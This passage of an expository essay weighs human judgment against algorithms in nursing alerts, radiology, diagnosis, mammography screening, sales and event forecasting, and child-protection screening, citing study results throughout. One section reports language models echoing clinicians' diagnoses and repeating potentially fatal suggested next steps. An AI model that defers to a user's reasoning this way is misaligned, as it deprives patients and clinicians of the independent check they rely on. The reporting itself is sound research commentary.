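MEWS and charting frequency had the same AUC, but charting raised fewer false alarms, since 19 percent of the patients it flagged deteriorated, compared with 12 percent for MEWS. Combining them worked better than using either alone, which suggests that they made some of their errors on different patients. In the researchers' test samples, 27 of every 1,000 patients deteriorated. At that rate, MEWS would flag about 54 of 1,000 patients and find six or seven of the 27, while the combined model would flag about 29 and find seven or eight. The reduction in false alarms is useful, but both methods miss most of the patients who deteriorate.

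Part of the gain may come from refitting the MEWS components rather than from the nurses. MEWS uses fixed points and a fixed cutoff, whereas the combined model fitted its own weights to the five components. A model fitted to those components alone might also have beaten MEWS, but the researchers didn't report one. Fitting can make a large difference, as in the sepsis study, where the fitted model did far better than the standard scores.

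The timing also makes the task easier than it would be on a ward. For patients who recovered, the researchers looked at the last day or so before discharge, when nurses probably check patients less often. On a ward, a system has to tell a deteriorating patient from one who is still quite ill but will recover next week.

How often nurses chart isn't a pure measure of their concern either. In the Brussels hospital, a patient's NEWS helped determine how often nurses took measurements. A doctor may also order hourly checks. Frequent charting may therefore reflect a risk identified by the score or the doctor, not anything the nurse noticed.

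### A place for judgment, or an input to a model?

Grove and Meehl, who accepted a nurse's observations as inputs to a formula, would probably count CONCERN as a success for their side. Nurses only have to care for patients as they normally do. They don't need to estimate a risk or weigh it against vital signs, because the model does that.

CONCERN has no signal to use unless a nurse has already noticed something and gone back to check. It therefore depends on human judgment more than a bail algorithm does, since age and criminal record are the same whoever reads the file. If a hospital replaced nurses' rounds with wireless sensors that record a pulse every minute, the number of readings would no longer depend on whether a nurse was worried. *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring*, a study of surgical patients, recommends that nurses keep making routine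 assessments alongside such sensors. Short staffing might cause a similar problem, because a nurse with too many patients may chart less about all of them, and the model could wrongly rate them as healthy.

The icon could also affect its own input. A nurse who sees a red icon may check the patient more often, and the model may then count the extra charting as further evidence of concern. The trial's results suggest that any such loop didn't do serious harm, but they can't show how much independent information the charting still contained once nurses could see the icon.

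Much of CONCERN's value may also come from alerting doctors to nurses' worries. A worried nurse learns little from an icon based on that worry, but a doctor who may not have seen the patient for hours learns that something has changed. The system passes on the concern without the nurse having to justify a feeling to someone more senior. When vital signs were normal, nurses on the three Dutch surgical wards called a doctor about only one in ten of their worries, so many of these worries may never reach anyone who can act on them.

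Hospitals can also let staff judgment override the score in one direction. Under the NEWS guideline, staff concern about a patient should always override the score if they think the patient needs more care. A nurse can use this rule to get help for a low-scoring patient but not to cancel the alarm for a high-scoring one. Its main drawback is unnecessary calls, and few hospitals can handle an unlimited number of them. Some bail judges made results worse both by releasing high-risk defendants and by jailing low-risk ones, and a one-way rule would prevent one of those mistakes.

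No trial has compared inferring nurses' worry from their charting with asking them directly. A rating takes a few seconds and can record things that charting can't, such as a nurse's confidence that a patient on hourly checks is fine. If nurses gave their ratings before seeing the model's icon, the hospital could test whether the ratings improve on the model's predictions, and stop collecting them if they don't.

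## Does it help if the person judges first?

A hospital that collects nurses' ratings could let the nurses revise them after seeing the model's score, combine the ratings and scores with a formula, or have the model rate some patients and the nurses rate others. Most experiments have tested something close to the first option, in which a person sees the AI's answer and then decides.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, each measuring the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They report the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

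| Comparison | Average effect (g) | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the person was better | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Using AI generally helped people, but when the AI was more accurate than the person, adding the person made the result worse. One set of experiments used the same interface and a similarly accurate AI for different tasks. The AI was right 73 percent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time by themselves and 69 percent with the AI. On the birds, they were right 81 percent of the time by themselves and 90 percent with the AI.

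Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. A simpler habit could produce the same pattern. Suppose a doctor always gives three quarters of the weight to their own estimate and a quarter to the AI's, and the two have an error correlation of 0.2. If the doctor's squared error is 1 and the AI's is 2.25, the mixture's is 0.82, which beats both. If we swap the doctor's and the AI's errors, the mixture's is 1.44, which is better than the doctor's 2.25 but 44 percent worse than the AI's 1. The doctor is no worse at knowing when to trust the AI in the second case, but the weights are wrong for it.

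In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after getting the AI's input. The meta-analysis therefore provides very little evidence on mechanical combination, where a formula sets the weights. Only three experiments divided a task between the person and the AI in advance, and their average effect of 0.22 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

### Newer experiments, same result

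The AI systems in those experiments were mostly older than today's language models. The same three researchers have since built a system in which AI agents find and read new studies of generative AI and extract the results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

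The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because most of the studies did not measure the AI alone. The AI agents may also have misread some papers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they describe as a sanity check.

Combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. This analysis was exploratory, and studies that divide the work may differ from the others in many ways, so the result is more a reason to run experiments on dividing work than evidence that it helps.

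Feedback may matter too. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reexamined the 74 papers in the first meta-analysis and found that most had overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether they had been right. Synergy was higher in the studies that did tell them, though this finding is tentative. Participants who never find out when the AI was wrong cannot learn when to overrule it, so the average experiment may understate what an experienced user could do.

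### What radiologists did with the AI's reading

The most informative experiment on why people use AI badly comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of particular problems and said whether to follow up. The experiment randomly varied whether they saw the X-ray alone or with the patient's clinical history, the AI's probabilities, or both.

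The AI was a 2019 model trained on 224,316 X-rays and had no access to the clinical history. Five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital assessed every patient, and the researchers used their average opinion as the correct answer. The main results held when the researchers defined the correct answer in other ways.

The AI alone had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78 percent of the radiologists. The radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked, since clinical history reduced their average error by 4 percent. But showing them the AI's probabilities moved their answers about 18 percent closer to the AI's without making them more accurate on average.

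On average, the gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a problem was absent, and got worse when the AI was unsure. They also improved when they had been unsure themselves, and got worse when they had been confident that nothing was wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how a person updates a probability. It works in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

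final log-odds = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (own log-odds)

Someone who uses the information perfectly has b and d both equal to 1, and counts as evidence only what the AI adds to what they already know. The radiologists' b was 0.26 and their d was 0.88, so they gave the AI far too little weight. That error alone would still leave them better off than not using the AI, because they would move in the right direction, only not far enough. But in the model that best fitted their answers, they also treated the AI's reading as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

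An invented case shows how this goes wrong. Suppose 20 percent of patients have a certain lung problem. A radiologist sees a faint shadow, reads the patient's history and puts the chance at 10 percent. The AI's estimate is 35 percent. Because 35 is more than 20, the radiologist takes it as new evidence of disease and, with the weights above, raises the estimate to about 15 percent. But the AI's estimate reflects the same shadow. If the AI's estimate for X-rays with a shadow like this one is usually 50 percent, then 35 percent is mildly reassuring, and the radiologist should have gone below 10 percent.

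Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in 22.5 percent of readings, the AI's figure would push a radiologist in the wrong direction if the radiologist ignored the overlap between the AI's information and their own. In those readings, radiologists' errors grew when they saw the AI's figure.

### Splitting the cases

If people can't combine the AI's reading with their own, a hospital might do better to keep the two readings separate. Agarwal and colleagues worked out the best way to assign each X-ray, given the AI's prediction, to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with AI. They assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and the AI's costs nothing.

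If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide a larger share, up to about 51 percent, and most of those cases should go to a radiologist who hasn't seen the AI's prediction. Compared with having a radiologist read every X-ray, this arrangement makes fewer costly mistakes and saves about $4.90 per patient. The AI decides the cases where its predictions are most certain, and radiologists decide the doubtful ones. Similarly, Rambachan's results in New York supported a fixed rule mainly for the safest and riskiest defendants.

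This is the best of only the three arrangements that the researchers allowed, and in all three, only the radiologist can combine the two readings. Elsewhere in the paper, they fit a simple equation that combines the AI's probability with the one a radiologist gave before seeing it. The equation has an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. So a radiologist's unaided opinion does improve on the AI's reading when a formula combines the two, even though the radiologist fails to combine them. The gain is small, and it requires a radiologist to read every X-ray.

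One problem with splitting cases is that a radiologist who gets only the doubtful ones will soon realise it and may start to see disease more readily. The experiment couldn't test for this because its radiologists read cases from an ordinary mix of patients.

Recording a judgment first also didn't seem to help the assisted radiologists. In one version of the experiment, 35 of them assessed 50 patients without AI and then assessed the same patients again with it. The researchers found no sign that the order of the conditions affected diagnostic quality.

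### First opinion or second opinion

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether it matters if doctors judge a case before or after seeing an AI's answer. Seventy American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour, giving likely diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse the case, compare its answer with the doctor's and criticise both.

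The researchers randomly assigned each session of doctors to one of two workflows. In one, the doctors saw the AI's analysis before answering. In the other, they answered using ordinary resources such as Google, gave the AI the case and their answers, and then revised them. Graders scored the answers without knowing where they came from.

| Arrangement | Average score | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% | 146 |
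| Doctors first, then AI | 82% | 146 |
| AI first, then doctors | 85% | 108 |
| AI alone | 87% | 30 |

The results for doctors without AI come from the doctors in the second row, before they saw the AI's answer. Both workflows clearly did better than unaided doctors, but neither beat the AI alone.

The 3-point difference between the two workflows could easily be chance, since the confidence interval runs from −1.7 to 7.6. According to the published version, the trial was large enough to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI first did 8.9 percent better, a statistically significant difference. But this was a secondary measure, the lower end of the interval is 1.1 percent, and only 27 doctors were in the AI-first group.

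If anything, the trial favours showing the AI's answer first. That fits anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A doctor who stays close to a stronger diagnostician gets a better score, just as the doctor in the hospital example became more accurate by moving towards the algorithm. We can't learn from the score what happened to the doctor's independent information. Everett and colleagues collected 146 sets of unaided answers and scored them as the baseline, but didn't combine them with the AI's answers by a fixed method.

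When the doctors revised their answers after seeing the AI's, their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. This gain might not hold if the AI were wrong more often, because the doctors had little way to tell its good answers from its bad ones.

### The AI can anchor on the doctor

The doctor-first workflow had a flaw that the researchers noticed only when they read the transcripts. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but the doctors had pasted the case and their answers in together. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of a doctor's first diagnoses in 48 percent of cases when it had seen them. When it hadn't, the figure was 3 percent. So when the AI agreed with a doctor, it was often repeating the doctor's diagnoses rather than giving an independent second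 opinion.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured the same effect in newer systems. They gave 61 difficult published cases to 21 versions of eight models, first alone and then with a clinician's reasoning. Each time, they told the models to do their own analysis. When the clinician's list of possible diagnoses contained the correct one, the models included it about 20 percentage points more often, partly by copying it. When the list left it out, they included it 5.4 points less often on average.

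GPT-4o lost 29.8 points when the clinician was wrong, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost none. Versions that spent longer reasoning generally lost fewer points, though not in every family of models. GPT-4o also repeated 78 percent of the clinician's suggested next steps that expert raters had judged potentially fatal.

When the person judges first, the two opinions are independent only if the AI isn't given the person's answer. A hospital can easily ensure this by running the model on the patient's record and storing its answer before anyone compares the two. A checklist or a bail score avoids this problem because it has no input for the person's opinion.

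### Merging opinions that never met

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined diagnoses that doctors and language models had made without seeing each other's answers. They took more than 40,000 lists of possible diagnoses that doctors had already submitted for over 2,100 written cases on the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform. They then had five language models diagnose the same cases and merged the answers with a fixed method.

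A simplified method for merging lists of diagnoses gives a diagnosis one point each time someone ranks it first and half a point each time someone ranks it second.

| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | inflamed heart lining | blood clot in the lung |
| Model 1 | blood clot in the lung | pneumonia |
| Model 2 | pneumonia | blood clot in the lung |

The clot gets two points, pneumonia one and a half, and the inflamed heart lining one. The clot wins although two of the three ranked it second.

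Groups that mixed doctors and models were more accurate than single doctors, groups of doctors, single models and groups of models. The Max Planck Society's summary, *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, reports that the models as a group did better than 85 percent of the doctors, yet when the models failed, the doctors often knew the answer. Adding a single model to a group of doctors helped, as did adding a doctor to a group of models. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analyses didn't find this kind of synergy on average.

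The advantage was greatest on open-ended questions with many possible answers, as one would expect. If a doctor and a model both give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, their agreement looks like confirmation. But when there are thousands of possible diagnoses, they will rarely name the same wrong disease if they err for different reasons, so any overlap between their lists is strong evidence that the shared diagnosis is right. In bail cases the question is yes-or-no, so merging the judge's answer with the risk score should help less.

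The study also merged the answers afterward, on written cases with the relevant facts already collected. A doctor at a bedside has to find those facts, which might make the doctor's contribution larger. The models were from 2024, and stronger ones may make fewer of the mistakes that doctors could correct.

### AI as one of two readers

Many European breast screening programmes already have two radiologists read every mammogram and discuss any that either finds suspicious. Researchers can therefore test independent readings on real patients by replacing one radiologist with an AI, which changes very little else.

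ScreenTrustCAD, a study published in 2023, had two radiologists and an AI all read the mammograms of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. If any of the three flagged a woman's images as suspicious, the images went to a discussion. The researchers could then count how many cancers each combination of readers would have flagged.

| Readers | Cancers flagged |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| AI alone | 246 |
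| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

One radiologist with AI did at least as well as two radiologists. The AI alone did about as well as the two radiologists, and adding one radiologist's reading to it caught 15 more cancers. This is direct evidence that a person adds something to a strong algorithm. But when any reader can flag a woman for further tests, an extra reader can't reduce the number of cancers caught and usually adds false alarms. The table also leaves out cancers that the AI and both radiologists missed, because those women had no further tests.

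In the largest randomised trial, MASAI, radiologists saw the AI's information before they decided. The trial assigned 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary double reading or to a system in which an AI scored each mammogram and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the low-scoring mammograms and two read the high-scoring ones. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.0 with double reading, and radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings. The AI group also had no more cancers that appeared between screenings. The system did better than radiologists alone, but the trial can't show whether it would have done better still if they had read the mammograms before seeing the AI's information.

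PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women published in 2025, included a step that came close to having the radiologist judge first. If a radiologist called a mammogram normal and the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software prompted the radiologist to look again. Those alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Overall, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. But radiologists chose when to use the AI, so part of that difference may reflect which mammograms they used it for. The software also labelled some mammograms as normal before anyone read them, so the radiologists weren't always judging unaided.

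### What judging first costs

The person who judges first usually takes longer. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who answered before seeing the AI spent 688 seconds on a case, compared with 631 for those who saw it first. Without six doctors in the doctor-first group who hadn't followed the instructions on every case, the figure was 723 seconds, about 15 percent longer than for the AI-first group. An extra minute and a half matters much more in a bail hearing that lasts under five minutes than in a difficult diagnosis.

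People may also defend an answer once they have given it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read animal X-rays with help from an AI. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Unlike Everett's doctors, they didn't take longer, though a modest difference would be hard to detect with 19 people.

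This stubbornness lowers accuracy if the AI is usually right when the two disagree, and raises it if the person is. Suppose a radiologist and an AI disagree about 100 X-rays, and the AI is right about 70. A radiologist who gives way 60 percent of the time, without being able to tell which cases the AI has right, is right on 54. One who has already committed to an answer and gives way only 45 percent of the time is right on 48. If the radiologist were right about 70 instead, giving way less often would raise the total from 46 to 52.

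A fixed formula avoids this problem because it uses the person's first answer, so nobody has to be persuaded to change it. But no experiment described here randomly assigns people to judge before or after seeing the AI's answer and then combines both sets of answers with the AI's by a fixed formula. Such an experiment would measure how much independent information people lose by looking first. The trials that do vary the order use small groups of volunteers, and except in the screening studies, the answers don't affect anyone's treatment.

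People could give different estimates when real decisions depend on them. Suppose a formula puts a quarter of the weight on the doctor's estimate and the rest on the AI's, and the hospital investigates when the combined estimate reaches 30 percent. If the AI's estimate is 10 percent and the doctor honestly reports 30 percent, the combined estimate is 15 percent and the patient goes home. A doctor who knows the formula and can guess the AI's estimate could report 90 percent instead, which raises the combined estimate to 30 percent and gets the investigation. Agarwal and colleagues raise the possibility of such strategic answers but leave it to future work.

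## Do human forecasters still add to machine forecasts?

Human judgment is easier to test in forecasting contests than in courts or hospitals. Forecasters give probabilities, and everyone answers the same questions. Their predictions don't affect whether the event happens, so selective labels aren't a problem.

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Metaculus, a platform where people and AI systems forecast the same events, asked whether China's youth unemployment rate for August 2024 would be above 18 percent. Its professional forecasters gave this a 6 percent chance because they expected a jump in July to fade as it had in earlier years, while the AI systems gave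 it 62 percent. The rate was above 18 percent, so the professionals scored (0.06 − 1)², or 0.88, and the AI systems scored (0.62 − 1)², or 0.14.

One question is weak evidence, and Metaculus lists this one among the AI systems' biggest wins. Over many questions, forecasters score best by reporting the probabilities they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 30 percent chance expects to score 0.21 by saying so and a worse 0.25 by saying 10 percent. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are, so they are only comparable between forecasters who answered the same ones.

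### Managers and the sales forecast

Businesses adjusted statistical forecasts long before language models existed. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues studied four companies based in Britain, whose businesses were medicines, food, cleaning products and retail. Software predicted each product's sales from its past sales. Staff from marketing, production and sales then met and changed the figure if they thought it was wrong, for example because they knew about a coming promotion.

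*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, gives the average error before and after these changes as a percentage of actual sales.

| Who changed the forecast, and how | Forecasts | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29% | 40% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 47% | 27% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32% | 65% |
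| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 41% | 29% |

Staff made the forecasts much better when they lowered them and much worse when they raised them. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, calculate that the manufacturers' adjustments cut the average error by only 3.6 percentage points overall, and that a ban on upward changes would have raised the gain to more than 20 points. The second figure covers only the forecasts that staff lowered. Averaged over all the forecasts they changed, the gain would have been about 9 points, still more than twice what the companies achieved.

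The percentage measure makes upward changes look worse than they were. If a company forecasts 100 units and sells 50, its error is 100 percent, but if it forecasts 50 and sells 100, its error is 50 percent. A few large overestimates can dominate the average. The manufacturers' median error after upward changes fell from 20 percent to 18, so the typical increase did not make the forecast less accurate. Downward changes may look better than they were, because a company that lowers a forecast, stocks less and sells out will record low sales even if customers wanted more.

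Before the manufacturers raised a forecast, it was typically about 10 percent too low, and afterwards it was about 9 percent too high. On average, staff had picked the right products but raised their forecasts roughly twice as much as they should have. A formula that accepted half of each increase might have kept most of the staff's information and removed most of their optimism. Downward changes needed no such correction, since they took forecasts from 14 percent too high to about 2 percent too low.

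Large changes to the software's forecasts were in the right direction more often than small ones. When the manufacturers made a larger than usual increase, sales beat the software's forecast 74 percent of the time. After a smaller increase, sales beat it 55 percent of the time, little better than chance. Larger reductions were in the right direction 79 percent of the time, and smaller ones 63 percent. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that people need nerve to make a big change, so they make one only with good reason, while they make many small changes just to show that they are doing their job. A consultant told the researchers that people in these meetings change more of the early forecasts than the late ones because they get tired. This adds noise, since a product's place on the agenda has nothing to do with its sales.

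When the retailer's staff raised the software's forecasts, they turned out to be estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand. If the software predicted sales of 500, they might write 550. A shop that wants to avoid empty shelves has a good reason to do this, so the very poor error figures for these changes are unfair to the staff. But the staff had never worked out how much risk of running out was acceptable, and other managers could easily have taken the 550 for a prediction.

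### Language models against expert forecasters

The sales software had no information about promotions. A language model can search for news, which removes much of the managers' advantage. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which ten copies of a model search the news separately and each give a probability. A supervising model looks for disagreements among these forecasts, runs more searches to resolve them and produces one forecast. Language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50 percent, so a formula then moves the forecast further from it.

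They tested it on ForecastBench, a public set of forecasting questions. These are the Brier scores on 498 of them:

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster | 0.108 |
| Superforecasters (people with outstanding records) | 0.111 |
| OpenAI's o3 model | 0.122 |
| Members of the public | 0.145 |

The gap between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. The human rows use the group's median answer to each question, so the system matched a small panel of superforecasters, not just a typical superforecaster.

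Alur and colleagues ran this test after many of the events had happened, so a search could turn up the answer. They estimate that 1.65 percent of search results revealed information from after the forecast date. Replacing the forecast with 50 percent on every question strongly suspected of a leak made the score less than 1 percent worse, so leaks probably don't explain the result. Still, *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of earlier analyses, cautions that most claims that AI matches the best people rest on events that had already happened, and that nobody had reliably reproduced them on large sets of live questions.

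The best live evidence comes from a tournament that Metaculus ran from January to April 2026. Professional forecasters had a comfortable lead when the year began, and in February Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. In the tournament, ten professionals and a team of the best AI systems answered the same 99 questions, and the AI systems couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. The AI team scored −1.25 against the professionals, where zero is a tie (95 percent confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37). In the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025, the score was −20.03.

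The AI team combined several systems, and nine of the ten professionals individually beat every one of those systems. Ordinary language models given a standard prompt were further behind. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, as of May these models were approaching the combined forecast of Metaculus's users but were still far from the professionals.

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that parity here means the two were statistically indistinguishable, which does not show that they are equal.

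Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time on 5 September 2026. AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang, a Texas man, built the winner alone and estimates that he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that AI systems took the top two places.

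The cup is weaker evidence than the spring tournament. Its entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and all its questions resolve within about four months. Entrants also earn the most points by being closest to the truth for longest, which probably favours a program that can update its forecasts whenever news arrives. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

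### What people add at parity

Even if AI systems now match the experts, averaging in the experts' forecasts may still improve accuracy. The squared error of an average of two forecasts equals the average of their squared errors minus a quarter of the squared gap between them. So if two forecasters have the same Brier score, their average beats both unless they always agree. If each scores 0.11 and they typically differ by 10 percentage points, the average scores 0.1075, an improvement of about 2 percent. If they typically differ by 20 points, it scores 0.10, an improvement of about 9 percent.

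In the spring tournament the professionals did better on 64 percent of the questions, but the AI team's wins were often larger. The two teams evidently made different mistakes, so an average of their forecasts might well have beaten both, but Metaculus did not combine them. It did find that AI teams of two to ten systems did about equally well, while a team of all 173, which included many weaker systems, did clearly worse. That is a reason not to give every forecaster the same weight.

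Alur and colleagues combined their system's forecasts with human judgment, in the form of prices from prediction markets. Traders in these markets buy contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. The researchers chose the weights for system and price that gave the lowest error on one set of questions, then tested the mix on other questions.

| Questions | System alone | Price alone | Mix | Weight on the price |
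|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 market questions from ForecastBench | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 14% |
| 1,610 questions from busier markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 67% |

In the busier markets, the price was more accurate than the system. Adding the price to the system's forecast cut the error by about 16 percent, while adding the system's forecast to the price cut it by about 4 percent. The 1,610 questions come from only 322 events, each forecast on five dates, so they provide less evidence than 1,610 independent questions would. Still, the 95 percent confidence interval for the weight on the price runs from 53 to 80 percent, which leaves little doubt that the traders contributed something.

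The traders' judgment improved the forecast, although the first row seems to show that it added nothing. The system's score in that row matches that of a version that had already received the price, so adding the price again couldn't help. Without the price, the system scored worse, at 0.085.

### Relative competence

Tiwari and colleagues found that their language models improved outside forecasts despite being less accurate. They use "relative competence" to mean a model's value given the forecast already available, and they measure it in two ways. Replacement advantage is how much the error falls if the model's forecast replaces the existing one. Combination value is how much the error falls with the best mix of the two.

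For example, a market gives each of 100 events a 70 percent chance, and 70 of them happen. A language model gives 50 of these events a 50 percent chance, and 32 of them happen. It gives the other 50 a 90 percent chance, and 38 of them happen. The market's Brier score is 0.210 and the model's is 0.226, so the model's replacement advantage is −0.016. But events happened more often than the market forecast when the model's forecast was higher than the market's, and less often when it was lower. The best mix moves 30 percent of the way from the market's forecast to the model's, giving 64 percent for the first group and 76 percent for the second. It scores 0.2064, so the combination value is 0.0036.

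In Tiwari and colleagues' data, the best mix of four language models alone scored 0.087, and adding outside forecasts improved the score to 0.073, a fall of 16 percent. About 90 percent of the outside forecasts came from markets or forecasting crowds, and the rest from statistical models. The language models were weak open models that couldn't search for news, so people probably add less to the best current systems.

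In the same study, a model's stated confidence predicted when it would beat the outside forecast about as well as guessing, with an AUC between 0.46 and 0.50. The model's past results against that forecast were a better predictor, with an AUC of 0.68. A system that let a model overrule people whenever it reported high confidence would therefore do badly, as would one that let unreliable bail judges overrule a risk score whenever they felt sure.

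### Human work the machine already uses

Machine forecasters depend on human work that comparisons between people and machines leave out. Alur and colleagues ran their system on live markets, where no search could find the answer. In the 64 markets that closed during the test, the system scored 0.100 with access to news (lower is better), and the market price scored 0.111. Without news, the system scored 0.361, much worse than always saying 50 percent. Most of the system's skill on these questions came from combining facts that journalists and officials had made public.

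Market prices also reflect human knowledge. When Elon Musk announced in June 2025 that his company would release its Grok 4 model just after 4 July, the market's odds of a release that year jumped to between 95 and 99 percent. A model given the price gets this information without reading the announcement, but it can still use it badly. In an earlier ForecastBench study, the best language-model forecaster had the price in its instructions and scored 0.109 on market questions, worse than the 0.096 it would have scored by copying the price.

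Machine forecasts now also influence human ones. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he treats his firm's AI like another professional, and Mantic's co-founder told Hürriyet Daily News that some customers use its forecasts when trading. If people form their views after seeing the same models' forecasts, their errors will become more like the machine's, as happens when a doctor sees the algorithm's answer first, and adding their forecasts will help less. A market price could then appear to reflect independent human judgment when it mostly reflects machine forecasts.

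Telling the Future argues that judgment matters less in forecasting than its author used to think, because people often rely on it when a proper analysis would take too long. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters about the Pope's travel for another. It didn't have to guess, as a person would if the same research took them a week.

People may still add value on questions that contests rarely ask. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did much worse on conditional questions, such as how a change of government would affect the chance of a market crash. Experts there thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters on such questions. Riviere thinks human judgment also has an edge on events several years away, but good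 AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this properly.

Human forecasts are also expensive. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch, another AI forecasting company, charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A government deciding whether to buy vaccines might pay $10,000 to reduce its error by 2 percent, but a company forecasting next month's shampoo sales would not.

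## Do people catch the algorithm's mistakes?

A person whose predictions usually add little might still be worth keeping in case the algorithm fails. Whether people would notice the failure depends on the kind of mistake.

Suppose a model gives a family a 10 percent chance of serious trouble, and the trouble occurs. This is an ordinary error for a model working as designed, because about one in ten families with that score will have serious trouble. Grove and Meehl's evidence suggests that people who try to correct such errors usually make predictions worse.

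A breakdown is a mistake the designers did not intend. It can happen because the inputs are wrong or the software fails. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in or around American pretrial agencies. One was a manager whose state had told its counties to fill in the software fields in whatever way made sense to them, so the same record could produce different scores. Breakdowns can also happen when conditions change after a model is trained. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, trained a child-protection tool on calls from 2010 to 2014, and a 2014 change to state law widened both the definition of child abuse and the list of people who must report it.

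### How the hotline works

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. State law requires the county to investigate calls that allege abuse, but for the rest, which are mostly about neglect, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*).

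The screener reads the allegation and looks through the county's records on the household, such as earlier calls, foster care and arrests. The screener then runs the tool, which uses those records to produce a score from 1 to 20. The score reflects the chance that the county will remove a child from the home within two years if it investigates. The version in use in 2016 and 2017 also predicted whether someone would call about the child again and displayed the higher of the two scores. If the removal score is 18 or more, the tool flags the call for investigation, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

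This is almost a human-first workflow, since the screener studies the case before seeing the score. But the studies of the hotline have data only on final decisions, so they can't show what a screener thought before seeing the score.

### When the scores were wrong

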